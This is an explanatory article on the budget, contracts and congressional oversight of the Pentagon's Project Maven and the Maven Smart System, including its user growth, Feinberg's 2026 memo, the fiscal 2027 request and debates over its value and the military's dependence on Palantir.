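Maven stayed under the House Defense Subcommittee after the transfer because the subcommittee also funds NGA. Section 8067 of the fiscal 2023 House bill barred the use of funds to separate the National Intelligence Program's budget from the Pentagon's. Section 8028 counted the House and Senate defense appropriations subcommittees among the "congressional intelligence committees". The members who had funded Maven in public tables could therefore still ask about it in closed sessions and write instructions in the annex.

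They also kept some control after the money was appropriated. Under the 2023 reprogramming request, the Pentagon needed congressional approval to move $103 million of that year's intelligence money between accounts, including the classified amounts.

Some oversight remained public, particularly in the Armed Services Committees. Martell testified for CDAO before a House subcommittee in March 2023. NGA's deputy director, Tonya Wilkerson, appeared the next month at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 National Security Space Programs* (2024). Seth Moulton, the senior Democrat on the panel, complained at that hearing that excessive secrecy about space made it harder for members to "advocate for increasing investment". Moulton was talking about satellites, but appropriators who wanted to raise or cut NGA Maven's budget had the same difficulty because they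 could not cite the classified figure in a public debate.

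## Contract ceilings and budget requests: the growth of the Maven Smart System

NGA Maven's budget is classified, but some of the funding for the Maven Smart System is public because it comes from another office. When the Biden administration divided Maven, CDAO paid for the platform's licences and managed its text tools, while NGA produced the computer-vision models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Reporters' figures for the platform include a contract ceiling of about $1.3 billion and a budget request of about $2.3 billion, neither of which is an appropriation.

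### What the platform does

Maven's first algorithms found objects in drone video and flagged them for analysts. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, shows those detections on a shared map alongside other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, the system drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, according to reporting by journalist Katrina Manson cited by CSIS.

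In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. The user selects the target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with the distance, fuel and time each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on surveillance feeds. Large language models let users question the data in ordinary English.

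NGA Maven supplies imagery models and the labelled data for them. In July 2024 the agency hired Scale AI for a year to label data for the programme, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. News reports often call both NGA's programme and the Maven Smart System "Maven", so readers can easily confuse their budget figures.

### From five commands to 100,000 users

In May 2024 the Pentagon planned to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The five were Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Command. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users.

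James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at a conference on September 22, 2026, that the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, and said the Pentagon was extending access to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau.

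Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate would give about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September, which roughly matches Mazol's figures. Mazol did not define "user", and the totals may include account holders who seldom use the system.

The platform has also spread beyond targeting. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). He listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data among the other uses (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon buys access through licences, so each new use can add to the bill. How much it has saved by retiring older systems is unconfirmed.

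### What the $1.3 billion means

On May 29, 2024, the Pentagon announced that the Army had awarded a Palantir subsidiary a five-year, $480 million contract for a Maven Smart System prototype. The work was to end by May 28, 2029, according to Thropp's *Palantir Books $480M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Prototype* (2024). The contract fixes prices but not quantities, so the government decides over time how much to order. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Officials said they expected more demand.

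Fiscal 2025 was the first year that the US military operated entirely under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The Pentagon could still more than double Palantir's contract ceiling that May because raising a ceiling does not require an appropriation.

Some reporters confused the contract ceiling with actual funding. *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* (SpaceNews) described Maven-related work as "funded at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029". The headline of *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) called the ceiling an investment and put it at $13 billion, ten times too high.

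The amount the government has obligated under the contract is unconfirmed. The award announcement gives the ceiling and the end date, which don't show how much the government later ordered. The closest public evidence is the budget for Mission Command Applications, the Pentagon programme that buys Maven licences. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million on the programme in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The two-year total is about a quarter of the ceiling, and it also covers engineering, cloud computing and other companies' software. Palantir's Maven income could still be higher than this total, because the military services have their own licence contracts.

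CSIS gives a slightly different account, saying the Pentagon added the platform to the enlarged contract only in autumn 2025. DefenseScoop's account is better supported because the 2024 award announcement already named the Maven Smart System.

Around the time of the May 2025 increase, NGA signed a separate $28 million contract to expand access to the platform. It is unconfirmed whether the $28 million is another ceiling or a firm order.

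### Feinberg's memo

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a status NGA Maven had held since 2023. He wrote that the status would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The system would also get its own budget line.

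The four-page memo contained almost two dozen instructions. The main ones were:

- The platform was to become a programme of record by the end of September 2026.
- Oversight and administration were to move from NGA to a CDAO programme office within 30 days.
- The under secretary for research and engineering was to take over from NGA as authorizing official, the role that accepts the security risk of running the system and its commercial cloud.
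- All contracts for the platform were to move to an existing Army agreement.

Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect every service's sensors, weapons and commanders. An office for CJADC2 might become the platform's permanent home.

The evidence that officials carried out these orders is incomplete. CSIS wrote that the move to CDAO had happened, and CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury* identifies Solsbury as the platform's programme director within the research and engineering organisation. But Harper's article on the conference, published eight days before the September deadline, mentioned Feinberg's order without saying that the Pentagon had completed it. It is unconfirmed whether the platform formally became a programme of record on time, or whether its contracts moved to the Army agreement. Finishing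 late would not necessarily have broken Feinberg's rules, since the memo allowed the research office to change deadlines that threatened service to users. In November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

NGA appears to have kept its imagery models. The quoted orders cover the Maven Smart System and its cloud, and Manson told DefenseScoop that "in theory" nothing would change for NGA's Maven. NGA referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

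The Pentagon's inspector general also still treats NGA as responsible for part of Maven. In September 2024 the office announced a joint review of how well the agency had integrated the programme, in DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024). The resulting report of February 2026 is classified. In June, nearly three months after oversight of the platform was due to leave NGA, the inspector general began checking on open recommendations from that review and four others. The notice, DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists NGA among the places investigators would visit. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense.)

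### The fiscal 2027 request

The administration's April 2026 budget documents include a combined $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related system that connects battlefield intelligence to weapons.

According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for Mission Command Applications, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the Maven Smart System. Another $60 million is for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections. If the $2.3 billion consists of this programme plus the Joint Fires Network, the network's share is at most about $300 million.

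| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | More than $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion | Request to Congress |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year | Plans for later requests |

SpaceNews reported that the $2.3 billion would cover five years, which cannot be right if the Pentagon wants more than $2 billion for Mission Command Applications in 2027 alone. The Pentagon plans to spend more than $9.6 billion on the programme over five years.

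Unlike the Pentagon's early forecasts for Maven, which showed a collapse after one year, these plans keep funding near the new level until 2031.

The $1.5 billion for one year of expanded Maven access is more than Palantir's contract ceiling through 2029. To spend that much, the Pentagon would need to raise the ceiling again or use another contract, which may be one reason Feinberg ordered the move to the Army agreement. According to SpaceNews, analysts at the investment firm William Blair think Maven funding will probably come under a $10 billion contract that Palantir won in 2025. That contract is probably the Army agreement.

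Budget officials attributed the increase to turning "fragmented deployments" into a system that every part of the military can use. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more about the initiative behind the $1.5 billion. That sum equals about $15,000 for each of the 100,000 users Mazol reported, but the money is for expanding access, and the planned number of users is unconfirmed.

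Maven's money also appears to be part of the regular 2027 defense request rather than the "mandatory" money, the administration's most uncertain funding. The 2027 budget combined $1.1 trillion in regular defense spending with a request for $350 billion in mandatory money, according to the Office of Management and Budget. Congress would have to provide most of the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to pass a budget law by simple majority, outside the yearly spending bills. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists $46 billion in mandatory money for an "AI arsenal" of computing infrastructure. It lists the $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network separately, without the mandatory label.

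Maven could still suffer if the reconciliation money does not arrive. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Mission Command Applications request includes some cloud costs, but the Pentagon could still have licences for more users than its secure computers can serve well.

### What Congress did with the requests

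For fiscal 2026, the relevant documents are the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-162* and the final joint statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. Negotiators wrote in the joint statement that instructions in the House and Senate reports still applied unless the statement contradicted them. It is unconfirmed whether any of these documents changed Maven's funding or required a report on it. The $240 million for that year is therefore the Pentagon's planned amount and has not been confirmed as enacted.

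The House Defense Subcommittee took up the fiscal 2027 bill in June 2026. The full committee approved it 34 to 27 on June 24, in what MeriTalk described as a party-line vote. In the House Appropriations Committee's press release, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026), members highlighted $1 billion for an autonomous-warfare group and more than $1.7 billion for two programmes that buy commercial technology. They did not mention Maven, although the request for Mission Command Applications was larger than either item. A press release covers only selected items, so the omission is weak evidence of what the committee decided.

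Ken Calvert, the subcommittee's chair, filed House Report 119-715 on June 26, and the bill, H.R. 9495, was placed on the House calendar the same day, according to LegiScan's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The report's figure for Mission Command Applications is unconfirmed, as is whether the report includes any cut or reporting requirement for Maven.

Senate appropriators focused on the use of one-time money. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* that in June they doubted Congress would pass another such bill. Their November draft moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. In the explanatory statement, they complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its previous reconciliation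 money almost a year after Congress passed it. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that they also cut the request for Golden Dome, the President's missile-defense program. It is unconfirmed whether the draft changes Maven's funding or moves any of the AI arsenal into regular spending.

That draft appeared on November 19, seven weeks into the fiscal year, so the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final amount for Maven. Later action on the bill is unconfirmed. Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon could not count on an eightfold increase for Mission Command Applications. If Maven's promised budget line is new in 2027, the ban on new starts could also apply to it, as it probably did to the NGA transfer in 2022.

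### Is the expansion worth paying for?

The best evidence for the platform is the staff time it saves. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting team from the Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 on the earlier team, according to an assessment CSIS quotes. Cukor, Maven's first chief, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A single system that combines the data could save much of the time spent gathering it.

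Stanley's claim that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign is weaker evidence. The count measures volume, which also depends on aircraft and munitions, and does not show how many targets were correctly identified. CSIS argues that the platform speeds up decisions without sacrificing judgment, because people still check the AI's labels, but CSIS gives no error rate. An error rate would be more useful than a count of strikes to appropriators deciding whether to fund wider access.

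A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the Iran war. But the official worried that the military might start "doing targeting off of" the platform instead of passing its suggestions to people for review, and suspected that the rush had left security flaws. Feinberg answered that a programme of record must meet "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". However, the memo also puts the programme and its security approval, which NGA previously gave, under the same part of the Pentagon. It is unconfirmed whether the approving official is independent of the programme's managers.

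Dependence on Palantir may be the hardest problem to reverse. The same former official said that making Maven the military's main command platform could lock it in "for a decade". The Pentagon plans to pay other companies to build applications for the platform, but those would still run on Palantir's software. The House committee's bill would require a "modular open systems approach", which means designing systems so that other suppliers can replace parts of them. That could reduce the dependence more if it applies to Maven's core software and not just to the applications that run on it.

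The Pentagon has already had trouble replacing one of Maven's suppliers. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until a 2026 dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to other models on classified networks. He promised not to rely on one model again. Replacing Palantir would probably be harder, because its software connects the data, the models and the users' daily work.

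Congress also has little basis for judging whether the spending is effective. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals. A dedicated budget line would at least show members how much they were giving Maven and which office was responsible for it.

Emelia Probasco, a defense researcher at Georgetown University, thought making Maven a programme of record would push the services to take care of training and maintenance, which they had neglected while it was an experiment. But she also credited its rapid growth to having "very little structure", and worried that the new status could stifle the innovation that had made it popular.
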